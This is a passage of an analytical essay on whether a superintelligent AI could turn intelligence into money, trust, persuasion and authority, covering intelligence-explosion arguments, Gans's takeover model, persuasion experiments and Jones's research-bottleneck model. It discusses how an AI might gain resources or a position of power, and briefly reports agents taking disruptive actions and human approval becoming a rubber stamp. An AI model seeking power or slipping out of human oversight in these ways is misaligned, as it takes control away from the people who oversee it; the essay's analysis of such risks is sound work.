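Bostrom argued that difficulty had been falling, in line with the top row. He imagined AI systems doubling in capacity every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, which he thought was in line with Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) and improvements in software. But the effort behind Moore's law grew. Thorstad cites an estimate that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Companies kept the doubling going by putting in far more people and money, which is evidence that difficulty was rising. Thorstad expects the same in AI once researchers have made the easy discoveries, and he thinks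 physical limits and slow steps such as building factories would slow progress further.

He also warns against extrapolating trends. A famous 1960 model, fitted to past growth, projected that the world's population would become infinite in 2026, but it has reached about eight billion.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) agrees that growth to infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. It also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, which could still be fast enough to surprise everybody.

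The philosopher David Chalmers also argues for an intelligence explosion, claiming that a slightly more able designer can produce a much better machine. His example is Alan Turing, who in his view was only modestly more able than an average person but could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. If so, the example doesn't even show that greater general intelligence produces better designs.

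Thorstad is less convincing about measurement. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and others, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains at chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks. For chess and Go, the survey used Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means expected odds of about ten to one and an 800-point lead means about a hundred to one, so a steady gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Progress can look linear or explosive depending on the scale, and nobody has a natural scale for intelligence.

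His doubts are also mainly about speed. They count heavily against a jump from human level to vast superiority within days or months, but much less against an AI that gets there over thirty years. A slow arrival would still affect how much power the AI gained because, as Thorstad points out, competitors would have time to build their own systems and everyone else time to react.

### What an AI has that no person has

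Chollet's comparison puts a superhuman brain in a human body. An actual AI would have several advantages that no clever person has ever had, and data on people can't show what they are worth:

- Developers can copy a trained model with all its skills, while every child has to start learning from the beginning.
- An AI can work through many kinds of problem much faster than a person and doesn't need to sleep.
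- Copies can work from the same memory, while people have to explain things to each other in speech or writing.
- A company with enough money and electricity can run more AI workers by adding chips, whereas the number of people depends on the birth rate.

Yudkowsky illustrates the inefficiency of human communication with a chess game between Garry Kasparov and "the World", a team of thousands of players who coordinated in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Kasparov won. It was only one game, but it suggests that a thousand brains connected by messages can do much less than a single brain a thousand times as capable as one of them.

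These advantages might matter even if each copy were no cleverer than a person. Boaz rejects talk of superhuman minds but thinks that a simulated population of average humans would speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one. The economist Noah Smith makes a similar argument on his blog Noahpinion. One of his examples is the German company Zeiss, which makes exceptionally smooth mirrors for chipmaking machines. Competitors can't steal the method because it consists of many small tricks spread among many employees, and nobody knows them all. Smith expects that an AI connected to cameras and sensors throughout a factory could pick up or reinvent such tricks quickly, which would depend more on its capacity to handle data than on great intelligence. This is speculation, but it would address one of an AI's main disadvantages, the lack of skills that nobody has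 written down.

In March 2026 Chollet restated his position in posts that Noahpinion quotes. He wrote that "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", meaning that it measures how efficiently a mind turns experience into understanding, and that this efficiency has a maximum. On this view, becoming more intelligent is like making a ball rounder, and at some point further improvement hardly matters. Chollet thinks clever humans are not quite at the limit. He accepts that machines will be faster and have better memory, but says people can get most of these benefits from external tools.

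Yudkowsky's coins show when this would be true. The best possible strategy for the 73 percent coin is to guess heads every time, which is right 73 percent of the time. Laplace's rule soon leads to the same guesses, so a superintelligence that saw only past tosses could do no better. Narayanan and Kapoor think elections are similar, and predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting them. But if a coin repeats heads, tails, tails, someone using Laplace's rule would always guess tails and be right two thirds of the time, while a person who saw the pattern would always be right. If the world is full of patterns too complicated for people to notice, humans are a long way from the best possible performance. Smith suspects the world may be full of such patterns, because language models learned to write fluently after linguists had failed for decades to find simple laws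 of communication.

External tools may not close the gap either. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, argues that a notebook can store 500 variables but doesn't let its owner think about more than a handful at once. His example is AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins from the interactions of all their parts, a problem that scientists with supercomputers had failed to solve. Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is a tool that people built and use. That reply works for a tool that does one job for its owners, but it is harder to make about an AI that chooses its own methods and carries out long projects, since people may contribute little more than the request.

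### After the AI results of 2025 and 2026

Language models now write software, hold conversations and do research in mathematics. Noahpinion reports that in 2026 one of them disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem that had been open for 87 years. Chollet's 2017 description of every existing AI as extremely specialised, in tasks such as playing Go or sorting images, is therefore out of date.

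Chollet's own tests, known as ARC-AGI, are more telling because they use unfamiliar puzzles, which a system can't solve by remembering answers. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score on the second version rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91 percent in 2026. The third version puts the AI in a simple game without telling it the rules or the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. People no longer have a clear lead even in learning an unfamiliar game in few moves, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence.

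These results don't refute his idea of an upper limit, because a model can beat the median tester without being nearly as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees. He also deserves some credit for saying what progress would require. The Decoder reports that he argued that making models bigger had run its course and that the field was moving towards systems that adapt to new problems. The teams that did well in 2026 relied partly on that kind of adaptation.

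His claim that greater intelligence alone would change little has held up better than his claim about specialisation. Smith thinks that machines smarter than people have arrived, yet he finds that most people still live much as they did, employment has not been greatly disrupted, and productivity growth is decent but unremarkable. We would expect this if the environment were the bottleneck, but we would also expect it in the first years of any powerful technology, before companies have reorganised around it.

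The ARC results also show how much an AI's situation can matter. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent when its harness, the software that connects a model to a task, carried forward only the notes the model had chosen to keep. It scored 99.9 percent with a different harness that preserved its earlier reasoning between steps. At medium reasoning effort, the same change raised its score from 38.6 to 98.4 percent. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the harness, but the harness only preserved reasoning that the model had produced, and a less capable model would have produced little worth preserving. The model and the harness multiplied each other's value, as skill and capital did for Ruth.

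Chollet was therefore right that a mind's performance depends on its situation, but the harness, which is part of that situation, was easy to improve. The better harness also cut the cost of the test from about $26,000 to $19,000. A company can give its model a better memory whenever it likes, but getting laboratories, licences or customers depends on other people.

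## Can an AI turn intelligence into money, position and trust?

Some people start with very little and get investors, employers or voters to give them what they lack. If an AI can't do the same, greater intelligence may make it a better assistant without making it much more powerful.

### Authority and trust

In a May 2026 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to make large numbers of people cooperate, and that people who worry about superintelligence misunderstand this. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and it gives him a lot of authority. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy give us the wrong intuitions because they reward strategic reasoning and leave out most of what matters elsewhere.

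AI companies make their models more capable by training them on valuable tasks such as coding. Patel sees no strong link between this kind of skill and power, and notes that physicists don't run the world. He accepts that a machine could have a politician's skills and ambition, but doesn't expect them to come automatically with skill at science. So he thinks automated firms will probably outcompete everyone else through ordinary capitalism, and doubts that a single AI will outthink the world.

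An automated firm has a big head start over a lone AI. It already has a bank account, licences, customers and the legal right to sign contracts. Its customers only have to decide whether to keep buying from the same company, not whether they trust a machine. Its managers can also hand over the work to AI one job at a time.

Patel overstates his case when he suggests that extreme power may be less correlated with this kind of intelligence than with height. There are too few presidents and dictators to test this properly, but among Swedish men, cognitive ability counted more than twice as much as height in predicting who became a chief executive. The cleverest people seldom rule because other traits, such as charisma and appetite for risk, also matter. But a candidate with an IQ of 70 would have very little chance of becoming president, however charismatic he was.

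Patel also borrows Garett Jones's argument that intelligence does more for groups than for individuals. A possible reply is that an AI is already a group. One reader of Patel's essay imagines thousands of copies that share the same goals and differ only in what each is working on. Among humans, the person who understands physics and the person who can win an election are usually different people, and each has to persuade the other to help. An AI might have both skills and not need that persuasion. I think this is a good reply to the picture of AI as a lone genius, but even copies that cooperate perfectly would need humans to sell them electricity and someone to pay for their chips.

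### Starting from nothing

Bostrom's view is almost the opposite of Patel's. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists six "cognitive superpowers": strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, economic productivity and improving one's own intelligence. An AI wouldn't need all six at the start, because if it were good enough at designing AI, it could use that skill to make itself better at the other five. Skill at code would then lead to power through the skills that Patel thinks matter.

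This argument assumes that winning people's trust is a skill a mind can learn, like chess, rather than something that depends mostly on who is asking. It also assumes that self-improvement works well, which Thorstad had good reasons to doubt, at least over short periods. An AI with all six skills would still have to get its first resources from somebody.

The economist Joshua Gans built a model around that last problem. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, imagines an economy in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. People stand in order of strength, s, from 0 to 1, and a person of strength s owns resources f(s). The AI starts with a strength of 0 and owns nothing. Reaching strength y costs it c(y), and additional strength never gets cheaper. The AI ends up with

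∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y),

which is everything that people weaker than y used to own, minus what the AI spent on becoming that strong.

Suppose people's resources are equal and add up to 1, so an AI of strength y can take y. If reaching strength y uses up y² in resources, the AI does best by stopping at y = 0.5, where it takes half of everything, uses up a quarter and keeps a quarter. At full strength, it would take 1 and use up 1, leaving nothing. But if reaching strength y uses up only 0.4y², each increase in strength brings in more than it uses up, so the AI takes everything and keeps 0.6. In this model, an AI that wants ever more resources doesn't always try to take them all, because gaining power may use up more resources than it brings in.

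Now suppose getting started also has a fixed cost of 0.1. Taking everything would still leave the AI with 0.5, but it can't start because it has nothing to pay the first 0.1 with. Gans points out that at each stage the AI must already have enough to pay for the next one, so a takeover requires the first step to be free. He notes that philosophers usually fill this gap by assuming that the AI can persuade people or trade services with them. In the example, one person willing to lend the AI 0.1 would be enough.

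Gans also concluded that a sensible self-improving AI would get what it needed through voluntary trade rather than by gaining power. He assumed that an AI can gain power only by switching on a separate AI that specialises in gaining power. The specialist would soon be stronger than the first AI and could take its resources, so a sensible AI wouldn't switch it on. Gans acknowledged that this argument fails if an AI can improve itself directly and still keep its original goals.

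His model also rules out coalitions, although Patel thinks power consists mostly of joining forces. Weak people in the model can't band together against the AI, and the AI can't recruit them. So I trust the model on the need for a first stake, but not on how far an AI could get afterwards.

### Capability without power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities may keep increasing indefinitely. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides the feared path to disaster into two steps: greater capability gives AI systems more power, and greater power leads to a loss of human control. People who fear superintelligence tend to think the first step can't be prevented, so they focus on giving AI good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step, for example by giving each system access only to what it needs for its task. *A guide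 to understanding AI as normal technology* restates their view as a long causal chain between improvements in AI and effects on society.

Their plan works better if AI can't easily gain more access through persuasion or trading, so it matters whether their predictions about AI's abilities are right. They expect AI to do no meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the limit that chance imposes on both tasks.

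Metaculus, a forecasting website, has repeatedly tested the prediction about forecasting by comparing a team of AI bots with its professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average scores against the professionals. A score of 0 would mean the two sides did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bots' score |
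| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance, whereas they had won clearly in three of the first four tournaments. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the professionals nearly tied with only the best bots.

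Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compares eleven tournament bots that used the same AI model but searched for information in different ways. Their scores were so close that chance could explain the differences. The search method apparently didn't matter much, although the harness made an enormous difference to the ARC results.

On another test, ForecastBench, the top AI systems have caught up with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, with little chance to update them, and worked largely alone, although teams usually do better than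 individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its human baseline is old and planned a new round for the autumn.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting. The prediction has held so far, but only just, because AI now forecasts about as well as they do. If both have reached the limit that chance imposes, the scores should stay close to zero. If AI is still improving, as it was when it passed the human level in chess, the bots should soon pull ahead. The change between spring and summer 2026 was too small to show which is happening.

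Robert de Neufville, an experienced forecaster, has moved towards the second view. In 2025 he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) he says they are now close. He works with a company that makes an AI forecaster. He thinks AI still has worse judgement than people but makes up for it with research, doing in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, the company's AI read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's documents. If better research keeps improving forecasts, people were further from the limit than Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

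### Earning money

A forecaster who is better than the market can become rich by betting. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (July 2026) reported that a forecasting company's founder told him its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a site where people bet on future events. That is a 57,000-fold gain, or an average of almost fivefold a month. Another founder told him that his company was beating the stock market by 25 percent.

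The first of these is the most striking evidence that AI can make up for a lack of money, because almost anyone could have supplied the first $35. In Gans's model, the cost of getting started was close to zero. But the AI also needed a person with a Kalshi account, and the $2 million belongs to people. Doubling $35 is also much easier than doubling $2 million, because a large bet moves the price and there may not be enough people willing to take the other side. Alexander also met these founders at a conference on prediction markets, and people whose AI lost all their money had less reason to attend and talk about it.

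Results from ForecastBench seem to point the other way. Many of its questions come from prediction markets, and entrants see the market price before they answer. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) calculated in August 2026 that none of the 527 forecasters tested had reliably beaten that price, after correcting for the number of tests. Of those with enough settled questions, 442 did worse than they would have by copying it. The two that came closest to reliably beating it were an AI system and the superforecasters, so people had no clear advantage over the market either.

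Both findings can be right. ForecastBench scores answers to every question, while a gambler can choose which questions to bet on. Suppose a market has the right price on 95 questions and a badly wrong one on 5. An AI that recognises the 5 can profit by betting only on them, but it may still score worse than the market across all 100 if it makes small mistakes on the other 95.

There is less evidence of this ability in large, heavily traded markets. According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times tested an AI's forecasts of American interest-rate decisions and found that they matched the market but did not beat it. The AI's own explanations indicated that it had relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says that its superforecasters beat the market on these decisions, for instance by being certain of a cut in September 2025 when market prices implied a chance of a little over 90 percent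 and the AI's forecast fluctuated below 90. However, one correct prediction of a very likely event is weak evidence of superior judgement.

Trading profits also tend to shrink as more people use the same tools. If everyone's AI can spot mispriced questions, their bets will correct the prices. The most profitable trader would then be whoever first had a better model or private information, and access to private information depends on circumstances.

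Most money comes from selling goods and services, and so far AI has had to do this through existing companies. In their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that companies need time to build products around a new AI capability and reorganise their work, and that regulations slow them further. They use this to explain why AI had not disrupted employment much by May 2026. The delay limits how quickly AI can earn money, but it shouldn't last forever. An automated firm that began without human staff would also have much less reorganising to do than an existing one.

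### Persuading people

An AI that starts with nothing needs people to agree to lend it money or give it a job, so persuasion is its most important skill. Experimental results on AI persuasion have changed quickly. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier studies and found that language models could match human persuaders, depending on how people used them. Together, the choice of model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation accounted for about 82 percent of the variation between studies. With only a few studies, however, several factors can easily appear to explain the results.

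Newer models are more persuasive than people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. The AI competed against experts including professional canvassers, debaters from the world championships, and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. These experts chose their own issues, did research in advance, practised for hours, and could win £1,000 bonuses. The AI was still more persuasive, even after the experts had practised against it and studied what it would have said at important moments.

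Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage came mainly from supplying more information, faster. When they made the AI answer at human speed and length, the coached experts were as persuasive as it was. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that speed matters in few real-world tasks, but persuasion seems to be one of them. This also means the AI didn't need any mysterious insight into people's minds to persuade them.

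Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people in an experiment lose nothing by changing their minds. The last of the four experiments partly addresses this objection, because people gave real money. The AI raised nearly three times as much for the charity Save the Children as canvassers from a British fundraising firm did. But the Knight First Amendment Institute essay had already pointed out about similar tests that people often give to charity voluntarily, so donations don't show that an AI can make people act against their own interests. That narrower prediction is still untested and would be hard to test ethically.

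In another donation experiment, reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), some people discussed a donation with an AI adviser, some discussed it with a human adviser and some did not discuss it. People rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations were about the same in all three groups. The two experiments may have had different results because an adviser has a different job from a fundraiser. Still, people evidently can trust an AI's advice without acting on it.

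Being a machine may even help an AI persuade people. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which an AI tried to change people's minds on matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that the AI was a person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many thought an AI's opinions were fixed, so they saw little point in arguing. I expect people would argue harder when the stakes were higher, such as if the AI were asking for their savings.

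Outside experiments, an AI's main difficulty in persuading people is getting them to listen. *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu about a news feature in *Science*, mentions that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI. Even if the AI moved each of those 73 by ten points on a hundred-point scale, a large effect, the average opinion among all 8,000 would move by less than a tenth of a point.

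Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI persuasion is working in the real world, even though political campaigns and intelligence agencies everywhere can already use these models. This argument is reasonable, but campaigns may be slow to adopt the technology, and a change of a point or two in public opinion would be hard to trace to AI. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also doubts that AI out-persuades professionals in practice, but stresses how little we know. Linch counts diplomacy, building relationships and holding a mass audience's attention as persuasion, and text conversations about policy test very little of this.

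Even people who listen to an AI may get in its way, as Adam Elkus argued in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023). His main example is Vladimir Putin, who had a dictator's power but planned the invasion of Ukraine with subordinates who told him what he wanted to hear. Elkus thinks an AI that relied on people would have the same trouble, since they would misunderstand it, lie to it and cheat it. He admits that this doesn't rule out an AI takeover. His argument does suggest that persuading someone once is easier than getting thousands of people to carry out a plan for years, and the experiments have measured only one-time persuasion.

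An AI that people consult every day already has an audience. Huxiu's article warns that if one AI became the usual way to search, shop and follow politics, even small effects on each user would add up to enormous power. In that case, its influence would come more from its position than from its eloquence, and it would have gained that position by being useful for things other than persuasion.

### Inventing things

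Patel gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Britain benefited much more from having many people like Trevithick than he did from being one of them. An invention makes someone rich only if they can build it, sell it and stop others from copying it, and each of these takes resources the inventor may not have.

A model that disproves a famous conjecture likewise gains nothing from it, because anyone can use a proof for free once it is public. If a model designs a valuable drug, the company that runs the model can patent the drug and pay for clinical trials. The AI might gain indirectly if the company then spent more on chips and gave it more work, but that would be the company's decision.

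Software is the most promising exception, since an AI can build the product as well as design it. In May 2026, Google said that a team of its agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan are somewhat sceptical, because the prompt was many thousands of lines long, Google did not release the code, and simple operating systems are a common student exercise, so the agents may have remembered much of what they wrote. But they accept that agents can now work on some projects for very long periods without getting stuck. If a few dozen agents can do this for less than $1,000, lack of money will stop few people, or AI systems with a small budget, from making software.

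Cheap programming helps someone with an idea and no capital, but it also makes it harder to get rich from software. When anyone can have a program written for $1,000, competitors can copy a successful one for about the same price. The valuable assets would then be ones that code can't supply, such as loyal customers or a trusted name.

### Getting authority

People often give an AI access before it has tried to persuade anyone. A personal agent that answers email and pays bills needs its owner's inbox and payment details, so the owner connects them on the first day. Intelligence still helps the AI get access, because people would not connect their accounts to a model that kept making mistakes.

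This kind of authority is narrow because it covers one person's affairs, and that person can disconnect the agent or cancel its card. But a single model may act for millions of people at once. Its copies share the same skills and faults, and together they have far more access than any human assistant ever had. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor consider an agent that controls almost every consumer device and could cause a catastrophic loss of data. They regard such a concentration of power as a bigger problem than the accident itself, and so seem to concede that an AI could gain a powerful position without scheming for it.

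Companies have more to delegate, and some have found it difficult. Meta planned to cut some teams by 60 percent and use AI agents instead, but abandoned the plan, according to an Ars Technica article summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (August 2026). The article also mentions agents taking "large-scale, disruptive actions". This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. But errors are a reason to withhold authority only until they become rare, and more able models may make fewer of them.

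Keeping a person formally in charge may not keep authority with people either. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think that if a human has to approve each of an AI's decisions, usually either the human starts approving everything without really checking it or the company loses business to a less careful competitor. In the first case, the AI is making the decisions, although nobody chose to put it in charge.

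Some ways of gaining resources don't depend on anyone's trust. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker who misuses AI doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt it. Slow-growing trust therefore limits theft and fraud much less than it limits honest business.

For everything else, a lot depends on whether people can take back the authority they have given. Voters can remove a president at the next election, and the user of a personal agent can disconnect it in a minute. A company that replaced its accountants with an AI and no longer employs anyone who understands its books would find it much harder to dismiss the AI.

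## How much does more intelligence help when other things stay scarce?

An AI with all the money, customers and trust it wanted would still have to wait for cells to grow. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says he thinks people should get used to asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon. He calls this the "marginal returns to intelligence". In economics, the marginal return to an input is what a little more of it adds while everything else stays the same. His example is an air force that has run out of planes and gains nothing by hiring more pilots.

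### Amodei's five limits

Amodei imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He expects five things to hold it back:

- The outside world has its own speed. Animals take time to grow, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and being cleverer might not help much.
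- Some systems are too complex to predict. If small errors in a weather forecast double every day, measurements a thousand times as precise buy only ten more days.
- People impose constraints, such as laws on clinical trials and their own reluctance to change habits.
- Physical laws set limits that no one can break. Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip has room for only so many transistors.

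Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around several of these limits in time. An AI that lacked accelerator data might help build a bigger accelerator, and experiments on cells in a dish might replace slower ones on live animals. Governments might accept a better system of clinical trials. Like Vinding, Amodei sees many bottlenecks, but he thinks AI could get around a lot of them within years. He applies the same reasoning to AI that improves AI, which he thinks will probably happen but will speed up the rest of science less than people imagine.

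Amodei's list of limits seems right, but it doesn't give a way to calculate how much they matter. An AI that did half of a scientist's work perfectly might double the pace of science or barely change it, depending on how the two halves of the work combine.

### Jones's model of research

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, took up Amodei's phrase in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) and built a model to quantify the idea. He divides research into many tasks, such as choosing a question, running an experiment and analysing the data. People can do all of these tasks, and machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, can do some. In the model, three quantities determine how much AI speeds up progress: the share of tasks that machines perform, how well they do those tasks relative to their cost, and how strongly the slowest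 tasks hold back the rest.

The last of these is the bottleneck parameter, θ. If r is the amount that gets done on each task, the rate of progress is proportional to

(average of r^θ)^(1/θ).

At θ = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, so excellent work on one task can make up for poor work on others. Jones assumes that θ is below zero, which gives the weakest tasks the most influence. At θ = −1 the formula gives the harmonic average. Suppose two equally important tasks both have an r of 1, and a machine becomes infinitely good at one of them. The ordinary average becomes infinite, but the harmonic average rises only from 1 to 2. Jones summed this up as "Bottlenecks kill infinities" in a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *AI in Research & Development* (2026).

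Jones also assumes that a laboratory divides a fixed budget between tasks in the best possible way. Let s be the share of research spending that goes on machines today. If machines became infinitely good at everything they already do, progress would speed up by a factor of

(1 − s)^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1).

In the United States and other rich countries, pay makes up about two thirds of research spending, so Jones usually takes s to be one third. At θ = −1, b is 1/2 and the factor is (2/3)^(−2), so infinitely good machines would make progress 2.25 times as fast.

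A hypothetical project shows where the 2.25 comes from. Suppose the project takes twelve months, with tasks done one after another, and spends a third of its budget on machine tasks. At θ = −1, if the budget is divided optimally, machine tasks also take a third of the time, so they take four months and human tasks take eight. Infinitely good machines would eliminate the four months and cost almost nothing to use, so the laboratory could spend 50% more on the human tasks. If the extra money gets those tasks done in two thirds of the time, the whole project takes five and a third months instead of twelve, which is 2.25 times as fast.

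AI could also take over tasks that people do now. If people kept only a fraction ρ of their current tasks and machines were infinitely good at the rest, the factor would be (ρ(1 − s))^(−1/b). The table applies Jones's formulas to the same project.

| What machines do infinitely well | Time left before moving any money | Time left after moving money | Progress speeds up by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
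| Half of today's machine tasks | 10 months | 8.3 months | 1.44 times |
| All of today's machine tasks | 8 months | 5.3 months | 2.25 times |
| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 6 months | 3 months | 4 times |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 24 days | Under 2 days | 225 times |

Jones included the first row because AI can't replace a particle accelerator or a laboratory building, and a lot of the spending beyond pay goes to equipment and buildings like these.

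The number of tasks that AI can do matters far more here than how well it does them. If machines became ten times as good at their present tasks, progress would speed up by 68 percent. Another tenfold improvement would add 22 percent to that, and even unlimited improvement afterward would add only about 10 percent more. Jones calculates that at θ = −1, a tenfold acceleration, roughly the increase in economic growth that the industrial revolution brought, is impossible unless AI takes over about half of what human researchers do. If AI took over 80 percent, machines would need to be only about ten times as good as they are now to produce that acceleration.

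The 225 depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that spending more always makes work faster. In the last row, the laboratory spends 15 times as much on the few tasks that people still do and finishes them 15 times as fast. If the extra spending didn't make those tasks faster, progress would be only 15 times as fast. The second is that all the machines improve, including the centrifuges. If half of today's machine tasks stayed as they are, Jones's formula would give a limit of about 18 instead of 225. Even an AI that did every human task perfectly could then speed up progress by no more than 36 times.

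Even the smallest figure in the table, 1.44, would matter a great deal if it lasted. Jones puts long-run growth in American productivity at 1.8 percent a year, and multiplying that by 1.44 gives 2.6 percent. Over 150 years, the faster rate would make the economy about 47 times as productive, instead of about 15 times. But a single burst of better AI probably wouldn't raise growth for that long. Jones cites evidence that both economic growth and Moore's law become harder to sustain as technology advances, in which case the initial acceleration would fade unless AI kept improving.

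### How strong are the bottlenecks?

All these results depend heavily on θ. If one third of spending goes to machines, infinitely good machines could speed up progress by at most 1.8 times at θ = −2, 3.4 times at θ = −0.5 and about 86 times at θ = −0.1. When θ is zero or higher, there is no limit.

Jones bases his preferred value mainly on evidence from research teams. In 2019 he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ separately in hundreds of scientific and technological fields by comparing the results of teams with different members. They found θ was below zero in every field, with a median of about −1.

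That is good evidence that weak contributions hold back strong ones in human teams. But the differences between team members are small, and Jones applies the estimate to machines infinitely better than people. This is the same kind of extrapolation as judging a superintelligence by the careers of clever people. Another formula could fit the team data just as well and give a very different result for a machine a million times as productive. A weak colleague also differs from a slow task, because an able researcher can often redo a colleague's work but can't make bacteria grow faster.

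Jones also points to tools that already far exceed human abilities. Economists now run some calculations in a minute that would take a lifetime by hand, but economics doesn't seem to have advanced at anything like that rate. He admits that nobody knows how to measure the field's progress. Economists may also have moved on to harder questions, and their progress might have slowed without the software.

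Jones's figures for the whole economy are more precise. Over five decades, the number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 10^17, while average productivity has only about tripled. This gap doesn't establish whether θ is below zero, even though it looks like overwhelming evidence of bottlenecks. If θ were exactly zero and computing made up 3 percent of the economy, the improvement in computing would multiply productivity by (10^17)^0.03, or about 3.2. Computers would then have had the modest effect that Jones describes, even without a ceiling. He also argues that θ can't be above zero where one failed part ruins the whole, as in a rocket, but θ could still be zero in those cases.

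I agree with Jones that bottlenecks are common in research, but I'm not convinced that −1 is the right value for an AI far beyond the human range. If the value were −0.1 instead, such an AI would transform science rather than just be a useful new tool.

### Mathematics and medicine

The model's clearest prediction is that AI will affect some fields far more than others. Jones expects that a superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking. He expects much smaller gains in drug development and particle physics, where experiments make up a large share of the work.

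Mathematics has moved very fast since Jones published his paper in September 2025. A language model disproved the Jacobian conjecture in 2026, and that November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed that had been open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Work on the problem needed no laboratory, patients or new measurements.

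The quick check matters as much as the lack of experiments. In his talk, Jones noted that getting 98 percent of answers right is very good in an exam, but that the other 2 percent can ruin a research project. If people have to find the mistakes, checking becomes the bottleneck. Lean checks proofs automatically, so an AI can keep trying until one passes.

One stage of drug development, choosing a molecule, suits AI almost as well. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, lists three conditions under which AI excels: too many possibilities to search one by one, a clear measure of success, and enough data, real or simulated. Choosing a molecule easily meets the first condition, since about 10^60 molecules might work as drugs. But researchers also have to choose which disease process to attack, and then test the drug in cells, animals and people. According to Jones, biologists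 regard AlphaFold as a huge achievement, but one that leaves most of the steps in designing a drug still to be done.

Suppose the tasks that AI can't improve account for 5 percent of spending in mathematics and 60 percent in drug development. I invented these shares to show how much two fields could differ. At θ = −1, an infinitely good AI could make mathematics up to 400 times as fast and drug development less than three times as fast. Even the drug development figure may be too high, because it assumes that more money can speed up the remaining tasks, and finding out whether patients survive for five years takes five years regardless of funding.

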